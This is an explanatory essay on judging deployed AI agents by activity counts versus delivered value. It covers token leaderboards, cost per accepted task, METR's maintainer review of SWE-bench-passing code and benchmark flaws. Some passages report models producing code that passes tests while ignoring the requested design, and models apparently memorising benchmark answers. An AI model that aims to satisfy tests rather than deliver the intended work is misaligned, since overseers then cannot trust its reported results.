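# Activity metrics and delivered value in judging deployed AI agents

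## What is counted and what is wanted when an agent is judged

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. It can read files, search, run programs or send messages, and it chooses each step based on the last. People now use agents in programming, customer service, offices and research, and in each field they have settled on some number to report.

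A programmer might ask an agent to find out why a web shop charges for delivery twice, and get back corrected code. The usual measure of this work is the amount of code written. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its agent Claude Code had written more than 80% of the code going into the company's own software as of May 2026. A customer-service agent answers a passenger who wants to change a flight, and the airline counts closed tickets, each of which records one request. An office agent turns a folder of sales notes into a report for Monday's meeting, and the office counts documents drafted. A research agent writes a manuscript on an unsolved problem, and the laboratory counts manuscripts.

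All of these are activity metrics, which count what an agent consumed or produced, whether or not it was useful to anyone. The benefit to the shop, the passenger or the science is a separate quantity, and it can stay the same or fall while the count rises.

### The steps from tokens to value

Work on the web shop's fault passes through six steps before it produces value. The first is input, the tokens that the agent consumes. A token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word, and providers meter and bill the use of AI by the token. Shore (2026), in *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI?*, the first of a series of essays on measuring software teams, describes an organisation of 170 people whose heaviest users each spent $21,000 a month on tokens.

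The next step is activity. The agent edits the shop's code and runs its automated tests, which are small programs that each check whether one part of the software behaves as the programmers expect. It saves its work as commits, each of which is a recorded, reversible change to the code. From the commits it makes an output, a finished item to hand over. Here the output is a pull request, a proposal to add a set of code changes to a project, which someone may review. Acceptance follows if an engineer approves the pull request and merges it, which adds the changes to the project's code. The step of use begins when shoppers get the corrected checkout in the next release, the version of the software that the company makes available to its users. Value comes last, when the shop stops paying refunds and losing customers over the double charge.

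Some work is lost at each stage between an agent's activity and the value it delivers. An agent can use tokens without committing anything, an engineer can reject the pull request, and a merged change can belong to a feature that nobody uses. The other fields have the same steps. A manager approves the draft report or a referee accepts the proof, and then somebody may or may not rely on the result.

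Beck and Orosz (2023), in *Measuring developer productivity*, describe a similar chain for human teams, with four links: effort, output, outcome (customers behave differently) and impact (revenue or other value flows back). They argue that measuring earlier in the chain is easier but more likely to make people change how they work in order to score well. They classify a closed support ticket as an outcome, which may be fair when people staff the support desk. But an agent that can close tickets itself can close one without leaving the customer better off, in which case the closed ticket is only an output.

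Most of the available metrics come from the first four steps. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a dashboard that shows lines of code accepted, the share of suggestions that users accept, daily active users and a leaderboard of the heaviest users. A companion page adds pull requests merged and lines committed, each with and without the agent's help, so the metrics extend as far as acceptance.

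Salesforce, which sells business software, measures the work of customer-service and office agents in "agentic work units". It presents the unit as a cure for "tokenmaxxing", the habit of treating heavy token use as a sign of work, which in 2026 went as far as leaderboards of employees' usage. According to Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?*, one unit is a prompt processed, a chain of reasoning completed or a tool invoked. The company has counted 3.8 billion so far, 232 million of them from service agents in a single quarter. An agent that needs twelve tool calls to change a booking therefore earns more units than one that needs two, so the unit still measures activity, though one step removed from tokens. In its favour, Salesforce told Axios (2026), in *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"*, that Singapore Airlines uses the units to track how long agents take to resolve customers'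 problems, which is closer to what a passenger wants. But Axios points out that Salesforce designed the formula, defines the unit and controls the benchmarks, with no outside audit.

### Delivered value as a sum

Delivered value is the benefit to the people the work is for, compared with what would have happened without the agent, less all costs. Written as a sum:

*delivered value = benefit of the results in use − benefit that would have come anyway − costs of running, review and repair*

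Review time is the time people spend checking and correcting an agent's work, including work they end up rejecting.

Suppose an agent closes 100 tickets in a month at a software company, and the company accepts 70 of them. Of those 70, 30 change things that no one uses, and 40 matter. Without the agent, nobody would have done 30 of those 40, and each of these brings a benefit of £200. Staff would have done the other 10 anyway, so the company gains only £100 of staff time on each. Running the agent costs £1,000. An engineer spends £30 worth of time reviewing each of the 100 tickets. Five faults get through and cost £300 each to repair.

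| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| 30 tickets that nobody would otherwise have done, at £200 | +£6,000 |
| 10 tickets that staff would have done, at £100 of time saved | +£1,000 |
| Running the agent | −£1,000 |
| Review of 100 tickets, at £30 | −£3,000 |
| Repair of five faults, at £300 | −£1,500 |
| **Delivered value** | **£1,500** |

The agent's net value was £1,500, but no one could work that out from the 100 tickets closed or the 70 accepted. Small changes to the example can also change the value a lot without a proportional change in the counts. If the agent closed 50 more trivial tickets at no extra running cost, the count would rise to 150, reviewing would cost another £1,500, and the net value would drop to zero. Those 50 tickets would be busywork, which is work that raises a count but adds little or no delivered value. If the agent instead closed only the original 100 tickets, but staff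 would otherwise have done all 40 of the useful ones, it would save £4,000 of staff time against the same £5,500 of costs. The company would then lose £1,500, with the same numbers of closed and accepted tickets.

What would have happened anyway strongly affects this sum, and it is the hardest term to estimate because nobody observes it. Greg Wilson, who teaches research methods to programmers, gives a typical example in *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026). A company adopts AI tools in January and ships pull requests faster by June, but in between it also hired twelve engineers, rebuilt the system that tests and builds its software, and changed its cloud provider. Without a comparable group that did not adopt the tools, the company cannot tell which of these changes caused the speedup.

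In *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (2026), Shore defines productivity as value produced divided by money spent. For the agent above, that is £7,000 divided by £5,500, or about 1.27. A ratio is useful for comparing two ways of spending the same budget, but it can make a tiny project look too good. An agent that returns £200 for £100 scores 2 but leaves its owner only £100 better off. Finishing work faster is only one component of either the ratio or the sum.

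### Three ways a count misleads

People can game a count. The standard reference is Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. Each bank picked the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, concluded in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney that he reprinted in 1984, that a regularity seen in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

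Goodhart's memoir, *Whither Now?*, offers a rough comparison from Britain. He recalls that the relationship he estimated for broad money, the Bank's preferred guide, failed within a couple of years, while the one for narrow money held. Most writers on software quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his original a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation. It is a good warning, but how much less reliable any given count of an agent's work has become still has to be checked case by case.

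In the same decade, Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, proposed a harsher version. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's law concerns the loss of a reliable number, while Campbell's also covers damage to the work itself. One of his examples is an employment office that rated its staff by cases handled and got hasty, ineffective interviews. When an office rated them by people placed in jobs, the staff turned to the easiest cases and neglected the applicants who most needed help. A company that rates a support agent by tickets closed creates a very similar incentive.

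Beck describes how Facebook began to survey its developers about their work and for a year learned a good deal from the answers. Then someone reduced the answers to a single score. The score came to be used in performance reviews, and after another year it became a goal. Managers ended up offering good reviews in exchange for good survey marks, and the company knew less about its developers than when it started. Counts of code are even easier to game. Wilson notes that developers make more and smaller commits when they know their commits are tracked, and that tickets get split once they are tracked.

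A count can also omit work that falls on someone else, even when nobody acts in bad faith. The interviews by Lyu and colleagues contain many examples. Between February and May 2026 they spoke for an hour or more with each of 20 practitioners from 12 organisations who build agents for software engineering, and they then surveyed 80 others. One interviewee said that a week's commits had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that "People have started to give up" reading them. Another described a backlog of pull requests from colleagues who worked quickly and did not review. A third complained that the burden of review had moved from the person who produces the code to the person downstream. In the worked sum, the hours spent on review are the largest cost, at £3,000. A dashboard of merged pull requests does not show those hours, so the developer who caused them looks fast.

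Some counts were never closely tied to value. Lines of code are the oldest example. Wilson observes that replacing 2,000 tangled lines with 200 clean ones is an improvement but registers as a loss. Pull requests are not much better, since one can contain ten lines or ten thousand. Shore grants, however, that engineers left to themselves tend to cut their work into consistent, logical pieces, so a steady stream of pull requests used to reflect a certain pace of development. Agents produce so much code that engineers struggle to oversee it, and without that oversight the work is no longer divided as consistently, even when no one is trying to inflate the count.

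The right fix depends on which of these problems a company has. Keeping a count out of performance reviews removes most of the reason to game it, but the count will still omit the hours people spend reviewing the agent's work, and lines of code will be just as poor a guide to value.

### Why people count anyway

Most people who report activity metrics know their faults, but a count of tickets or pull requests takes almost no effort to collect, is ready the same day, and lets a manager compare months or teams. Value is harder to measure, partly because it arrives late. Shore simulates a team whose AI tools double both its output and its maintenance costs. The early gain is gone after five months, and the team then settles at a lower level than if it had never adopted the tools. A company that measured at three months would have reported a success.

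Value is also hard to attribute. Beck and Orosz take the extreme case of a firm that measures only profit, where everyone works toward the same goal but no one can say who contributed how much. They have some sympathy for executives who want more than that. Beck remembers a meeting at which the head of a sales team reported $520,000 against a target of $600,000 and explained the shortfall. Engineering then reported that it had shipped Feature A and was slightly behind on something else. An executive who pays for both departments will ask engineering for a number, and if the engineers have none, a consultant will provide one. In *Fragments* (2026), Martin Fowler, a veteran writer on software, says that productivity cannot be measured at all, so any metric is weak evidence at best. He admits to making some use of one that Wilson rejects, asking developers whether they feel more productive.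 I think this is reasonable as long as whoever uses the evidence treats it as weak.

An interview by Lyu and colleagues shows how weak the link between activity and value can be. The interviewee's organisation had gone from about four million lines of AI-generated code a year to a projected fifteen million a month, 45 times the earlier rate, but the interviewee had no way of "tying that to a pounds number". "Clearly the AI tool is doing something", the interviewee said, but how much value it had added remained unknown. This is one person's account, and all the participants build agents for a living, most of them at large technology companies. They have good reason to put a high figure on the benefit if they can find one, which makes the admission more telling.

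The same practitioner still watched the number of lines as a "canary in a coal mine", believing that a sudden rise deserves attention but that nobody should manage performance by it. Of the practitioners surveyed, 65.8% rated that approach effective. To judge the benefit itself, teams fell back on softer signs, such as projects finishing early, fewer people leaving, and employees having more time to spend in the company pool, which the practitioner called the swimming-pool metric.

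## Token counts: the usage leaderboards of 2026

Token counts are the activity metric furthest from value, yet several large technology companies ranked their employees by them in the spring of 2026. The best-known ranking was at Meta. In April, The Information reported that an employee had built a leaderboard on Meta's intranet called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. It covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the 250 heaviest users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend", "Session Immortal" and "Cache Wizard".

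Meta's employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each, or as much text as 5,000 novels. Agents use so many because they send their instructions, files and earlier steps back to the model at every new step, and the same text counts toward the total each time. The top user averaged 281 billion tokens, roughly 400 times the mean. Neither Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, nor Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, made the top 250.

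Estimates of what this usage cost depend on the assumed price per token, and none of the figures here is Meta's actual bill. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, assumed $5 per million tokens, the lowest rate for Claude Opus 4.6, and estimated more than $1.4 million for the top user alone. At that rate, the whole company's usage would cost about $300 million. Gergely Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, estimated the total at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, which implies about $15 per million tokens. Orosz guessed that discounts might reduce the total to somewhere above $100 million.

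The leaderboard went down two days after the news broke. A notice in its place described it as "a fun way for people to look at tokens" and attributed the closure to the leak of its data. Orosz wrote that Meta had abolished it after a backlash, but Meta told Munis that the employee took it down unprompted. Meta's head of personnel had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, though none of the reports shows that a rank on the leaderboard affected anyone's pay.

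### How employees raised their counts

The best-documented case of inflated token counts is at Amazon, which had set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and tracked token use on internal leaderboards. In the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*, several employees said that colleagues were running MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents, on unnecessary work to raise their token counts. Amazon had promised not to use the figures in performance evaluations, but staff did not believe it, and one said that "managers are looking at it."

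One of Amazon's rankings, KiroRank, scored employees on their activity on the company's own coding platform. Senior vice-president Dave Treadwell later told staff that KiroRank was well intended but had created extra costs, and added, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI" (The Decoder, *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*). The company closed it on 29 May. Amazon told Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We may be flying blind’*, that KiroRank was a trial version that only some employees used, and that it discourages measuring developers' productivity by tokens.

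The accounts from other companies are more vivid but have less evidence behind them. Orosz spoke to a few engineers at Meta, who described agents that used huge numbers of tokens for little result. They also said that people at the top of the leaderboard were doing throwaway work, which anyone could see by reading their prompts. An engineer at Microsoft, who was new to the job and afraid of seeming to use too little AI, listed three habits: asking an agent questions that the documentation already answers, having it prototype features that nobody will ever build, and giving it work that is faster to do by hand.

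An engineer told Orosz that a widget on Salesforce employees' screens showed the minimum they were each expected to spend, which was $170 a month at the time across two coding tools. Employees could also look up what any colleague had spent. Many worked out the average and used just enough tokens to stay slightly above it, some by asking the tools for products unrelated to their jobs.

Employees of at least four companies padded their token counts, as Goodhart's law would predict. No report estimates what share of Meta's 60 trillion tokens was waste, and the accounts of a handful of anonymous engineers are not enough to establish how much padding there was. Fear seems to have driven as much of the padding as competition did. The engineers at Microsoft and Salesforce wanted to avoid the bottom of the leaderboard and had no interest in reaching the top.

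### The case for rewarding use

Companies had a reason to push employees to use AI. Conaway (2026) reports in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, an essay for the software research programme DORA, that around 30% of developers trust AI's output a little or not at all. People who distrust a tool rarely learn what it can do. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, that "humans are rigid in how they do things" and that most will not try something new without an incentive. On this view, some padding is acceptable if it gets sceptics started, and a few discoveries can make up for a lot of waste.

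A ranking can also help managers find those discoveries. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, built a token leaderboard in 2025, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Orosz that he asks the heaviest users what they are working on. He has since learned more from looking at which developers have the highest cost per token, because they tend to be doing the most complex work. Shopify now calls the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also automatically cuts off anyone whose spending jumps within a day until they confirm that the increase was intentional, which has caught runaway agents. All of this is Thawar's own account, but padding the token count does little harm when it is used this way, because a person looks at the work behind the number.

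Bosworth made the boldest claim for heavy use. He said his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive". If so, Meta gets the work of at least five engineers for the price of two, and limiting token use would be foolish. But Bosworth did not say how he measured productivity, and his best engineer was presumably already productive before spending so much on tokens. Others who argued for high spending had a financial interest in it. Jensen Huang, who said he would be "deeply alarmed" if a $500,000 engineer used less than $250,000 of tokens, runs Nvidia, the leading maker of the chips that process them. Bergmann (2026) points out in *What is tokenmaxxing?* that the venture capital firm Sequoia, one of whose partners declared that "we all should be tokenmaxxing", owns stakes in Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bergmann's employer, IBM, also has a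 financial interest in the debate, because it sells advice on using AI more carefully.

Data relating tokens to output per developer are scarce. Conaway repeats a claim by the blogger Adnan Masood that the teams with the largest budgets often deliver only marginally more software at ten times the cost, without saying how many teams this covers or how anyone measured them. *Token-to-Work Efficiency Only Works When You Decide What Counts as Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports a better-defined result from Cursor, which sells a coding agent. Cursor gave one building task to several mixes of models and found similar quality from all of them, although total costs ranged about eightfold, from $1,339 to $10,565. However, this result covers only one task and compares models, while a leaderboard compares people.

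### From quotas to caps

By summer, high bills had led some companies to limit employees' token use. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped employees at $1,500 of tokens a month, according to *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026). Uber's chief operating officer had said that the spending was getting "harder to justify" because the company could not connect it to better features or more productive developers. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists Meta and AT&T among the other companies setting limits. One Microsoft employee reportedly spent $28,000 in 28 days before a crackdown, according to *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month* (Landymore, 2026).

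Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token has fallen more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models doubled in about half a year as companies responded to cheaper tokens by running more agents.

A cap stops the worst waste, and it may be the best option for a firm that cannot tell good use from bad. But a low token count, like a high one, does not show how much value the work delivered. If an engineer's time costs £60 an hour, using £20 of tokens to save an hour leaves the company £40 better off. Under a tight cap, the same engineer does the job by hand, so the token count falls but the company loses that saving. Someone short of tokens can also skip having the agent check its own work, which leaves more work for a reviewer. A uniform limit of $1,500 a month most restricts the people who have found the most valuable uses, as well as those running agents for show.

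Rike and Buchanan report that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, cut the average cost of an AI code review from $2.43 to $0.77 by changing its software and its choice of models. The lower cost alone doesn't show whether the reviews stayed useful, but Cloudflare also counted how many of the system's findings programmers acted on over the same period. They acted on 145 per thousand reviews before the changes and 132 after, a difference within the margin of error.

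### Cheap tokens and expensive jobs

A company that switches to a model with cheaper tokens may end up spending more. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft, compared every pair of eight models on each of twelve sets of tasks, from competition mathematics to work for agents. In 32% of the comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more in total. The first version of the paper, from March, put the share at 21.8% (55 of 252 comparisons), using nine sets of tasks and a slightly older line-up of models.

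The explanation lies in how providers charge:

*cost of a job = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens*

The price list fixes the two prices, but the number of tokens depends on the model. Most of the difference comes from thinking tokens, which a model generates while reasoning before it answers and which providers bill as output. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two models solved the same competition problem about the odds of winning a lottery. GPT-5.2 produced 1,023 tokens at $14 per million, costing 1.4 cents. Gemini 3 Flash was priced at only $3 per million but produced 12,335 tokens, costing 3.7 cents. When the researchers recalculated every bill without charging for thinking tokens, the average number of reversals per set of tasks fell from 6.1 to 1.8. For agents, the cost also depends on the number of steps, since one model may interact with its environment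 ten times as often as another on the same job.

The model with the lower list price still cost less in about two thirds of the comparisons, so list prices are a poor guide but not a useless one. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) notes two limits of the study. It ran each model at a single reasoning setting, though buyers can often adjust the effort. It also analysed cost separately from quality, and a model that costs more per job may also get more jobs right.

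Newer models show the same pattern. MindsHub's *LLM Cost per Task* uses figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare Qwen3.8-Max with GPT-6 Astra. Qwen3.8-Max is priced 88% lower per output token, but it cost more per task ($10.02 against $6.24) and scored lower on quality (34 against 57).

### Cost per accepted task

The natural fix is to measure the cost per successful task. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), by its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, defines this as the full cost, including employees' time, review, retries and rework, divided by the number of tasks that met the required standard. The definition is sound, though it suits OpenAI, whose best models have expensive tokens. It includes the cost of failed attempts, and it also counts the cost of review, which a token bill omits.

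Suppose a company gives the same 100 tasks to a cheap model and an expensive one. A careful reviewer spends £4 worth of time on each result, and a hasty one spends £1.

| | Cheap model, careful reviewer | Expensive model, careful reviewer | Cheap model, hasty reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | £50 | £150 | £50 |
| Review | £400 | £400 | £100 |
| Tasks accepted | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| **Cost per accepted task** | **£9.00** | **£6.88** | **£1.67** |

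With careful review, the expensive model scores better, even though its tokens cost three times as much. But the hasty reviewer, who accepted 40 pieces of work that a careful reviewer would have sent back, gets the best score in the table. If each of those costs £20 to find and undo later, the total cost rises to £950, or £19 for each of the 50 sound results.

Rike and Buchanan warn that unless someone audits the standard of acceptance, a team can raise its score by loosening it. The risk is greatest when whoever accepts the work also gains from a high count, such as a developer who approves their own agent's output or a vendor that bills by the solved case. One safeguard they cite lets the customer overrule the first verdict. The finance writer Ben Murray reverses the charge for a resolved support request if the customer comes back within seven days.

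Even when calculated honestly, cost per success leaves out what a success is worth. Rike and Buchanan cite a test by two AI companies, Arize and Fireworks, in which the cheapest of ten models cost $0.054 per success and GPT-5.5 cost $0.636, almost twelve times as much. But the cheapest model passed only 33% of its tasks, while GPT-5.5 passed 67%. On 100 tasks, GPT-5.5 would therefore deliver 34 more successes for about $41 more, or $1.20 for each additional success. For anyone to whom a finished task is worth more than that, GPT-5.5 is the better choice despite its much higher cost per success. The measure also doesn't show whether anyone needed the work. The Microsoft engineer's unwanted prototypes could all have met their specification at a very low cost per accepted task.

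The assessment then depends on what counts as done. Friar suggests that this might mean a resolved customer issue for a support team and "a code change that passes its tests" for engineers. Tests are quick and cheap to run, and flattery doesn't affect their results, but they check only what someone thought to write down.

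## Passing tests: maintainers review code that a benchmark marked correct

AI companies compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. For much of 2024 and 2025, the standard benchmark for coding agents was SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem began as an issue (a reported fault or request) that a programmer later resolved with a pull request. An agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own solution.

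A program then runs two sets of tests on the result, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). One set fails on the old code and should pass only if the change resolves the issue. The other set passes on the old code and must still pass afterwards, to show that the change broke nothing those tests cover. The agent never sees the tests, and it gets credit for a problem only if all of them pass. Its score is the percentage of problems it gets credit for.

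These tests miss whatever nobody thought to check. They also ignore how the code is written, which matters to whoever has to change it next. In one example from *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), agents had to route all of a program's warnings through one new function. When a warning ran to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and wrote the rest straight to the error output. The printed text is the same either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of a multi-line warning will reach it. The project's maintainer, who helps decide which changes go into its code, counted bypassing the function as a reason to refuse the change.

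### What the maintainers decided

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how often maintainers would reject work that had passed the benchmark's tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of its 500 problems. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one on Sphinx, which generates documentation; and one on pytest, a tool for running tests. The code came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

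The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. For the main analysis, the maintainers reviewed only changes that had passed the tests, and METR counted all the others as changes they would reject.

METR also slipped in 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average human change as 90% of the way to being ready to merge, so many of the refusals probably concerned finishing touches on which reviewers differ. An agent's raw acceptance rate would include the effect of this strictness, so METR divided it by the human rate:

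*adjusted score = share of the model's changes accepted ÷ share of human changes accepted*

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human changes pass the tests.

On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these two gaps imply the following averages for the five models:

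| | AI changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 100% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 23% | 68% |
| Accepted, adjusted by the human rate | 33% | 100% |

According to METR's summary, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass, even after the adjustment. Based on these averages, they would reject about six in ten before the adjustment and four in ten after it.

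The standard error understates the uncertainty in the gap because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% human rate, which comes from only 47 changes. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 55% to 81%, which would still leave a gap of 16 to 30 points. The gap also appeared in each project separately, at 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest.

METR also expressed the results as a time horizon, which is how long a task would take a person if a model succeeds at it half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' reviews. Both figures are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length and METR had to extrapolate.

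### Why they refused

Maintainers who rejected a change chose a main reason. Some changes did not resolve the issue or had bugs, and others broke code elsewhere in the project. The mildest complaint was poor quality, such as long-winded code or code that did not follow the project's conventions.

The mix of failures differed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing changes that did not work properly. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's changes hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, though many of its failures were now badly written code rather than failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in how well its code was written, and GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models there. A company that looked only at test scores would therefore have missed most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement.

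The gap may come partly from how companies train models. A METR researcher points out that any task a program can mark can also be used for training, and that companies train their models heavily on such tasks. This makes it hard to build an automatically marked benchmark that does not overstate how well the models do at other work.

The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

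*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same data to argue for a stronger claim, that merge rates did not improve at all after early 2025. Its evidence is that a flat line fits METR's points slightly better than a rising one. Five models are too few to settle this. One commenter also objects that three of the five were Sonnets, Anthropic's mid-priced line, and that a series of flagship models might have shown an increase.

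### How far the result carries

Each agent had a single attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. Many of the refused changes might have needed only one more round of revision, so METR does not claim that agents can't write code that maintainers would merge. METR also thinks that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems.

The reviewers worked without continuous integration, which automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on every proposed change. Instead, METR told them that the changes had passed an automated grader. Some reviewers may have recognised the human changes, which had been part of their projects for years. If so, the 68% is too high and the gap is overstated. On the other hand, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, a fault that would normally lead a maintainer to send a change back. The human changes were also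 small, averaging about 17 lines, so the study provides little evidence about large features.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, expects such gaps to close quickly, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. If capabilities double every three to six months, even a tenfold gap would close soon.

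In a smaller comparison in 2025, METR's own staff had reviewed one model's passing work on 18 tasks. Those tasks were much harder, with human solutions averaging more than 500 lines, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

In June, Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, published FrontierCode, the closest thing to a repeat with 2026 models. More than 20 maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and specified in advance what would make them reject a change. Programs and language models apply those criteria, which cover the quality of the agent's own tests and whether it changed more than necessary. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero.

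Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in mid-2026, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Lu and colleagues made the tasks difficult on purpose, so these scores are not comparable with METR's. They do show that the model still often fell short of a maintainer's standard on hard tasks.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* allows a more direct comparison because it has two scores for the same work. The "basic" solve rate counts solutions that function correctly, and the "tasteful" rate counts those that also meet a quality standard. An automated judge rather than a maintainer applies that standard, rating, for instance, whether the change is as small as possible and fits the existing code.

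| | Working solutions | Working and well made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (newer) | 61.8% | 39.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (newer) | 60.0% | 36.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (newer) | 57.9% | 34.7% |

The July figures come from *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026). GPT-5.5 then had a clear lead on working solutions but ranked behind all three Claude models in the comparison once quality counted, so a buyer would have chosen a different model depending on which measure they used.

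The three newer models' scores fall by 22 or 23 points between the columns. That is close to METR's 24, although the tasks and the judge are different. Quality has also improved, with 61% of GPT-6 Astra's working solutions meeting the quality standard, against 28% of GPT-5.5's. This fits METR's view that poor quality was not a fixed limit on what agents can do.

### Good work that fails the tests

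Tests can also fail a change that a maintainer would accept. METR gave its maintainers 31 failed changes, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had failed valid work. However, it did not pick these changes at random, and 27 issues is a very small sample. *SWE-bench Verified*, by Epoch AI, whose test runs METR used, puts the share of faulty problems at 5–10%.

OpenAI found a much higher share among the hardest problems. It took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the description had serious flaws. More than a third of the 138 had tests that required details a programmer could reasonably have chosen differently. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentioned, so a correct fix that used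 another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. One problem described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them can be solved fairly, the highest fair score is about 84%. Claude Fable 5 had reached 95% by June 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site. Some of the flawed problems may have been just very hard, but memorization is another likely explanation, since the projects are public and companies train models on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of the task and the human fix when given only a problem's identifier. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended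 a successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation after the best models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks in eight months. It reported a second audit, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Many again had overly strict tests, but the human reviewers also judged that in 9.4% of the tasks the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. A score on this benchmark therefore contains both kinds of error, and they do not reliably cancel out.

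These audits also affect how to read METR's 24-point gap, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. If OpenAI is right about the hardest problems, maintainers would have accepted some of those changes, and the true gap is somewhat smaller. Their verdicts on the changes that passed do not depend on this assumption.

### A compiler that passed 99% of its tests

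In early 2026, two companies announced large pieces of software that groups of agents had built with almost no human help. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes Anthropic's project. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can carry out. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

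Much of what these counts suggested was true. The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three processor families, as well as widely used databases and the game Doom. Building Linux is a far harder check than a suite of small tests, because one wrong instruction can stop the system from starting. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, calls the project a milestone. *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) compares the compiler to a "competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong undergraduate team might produce.

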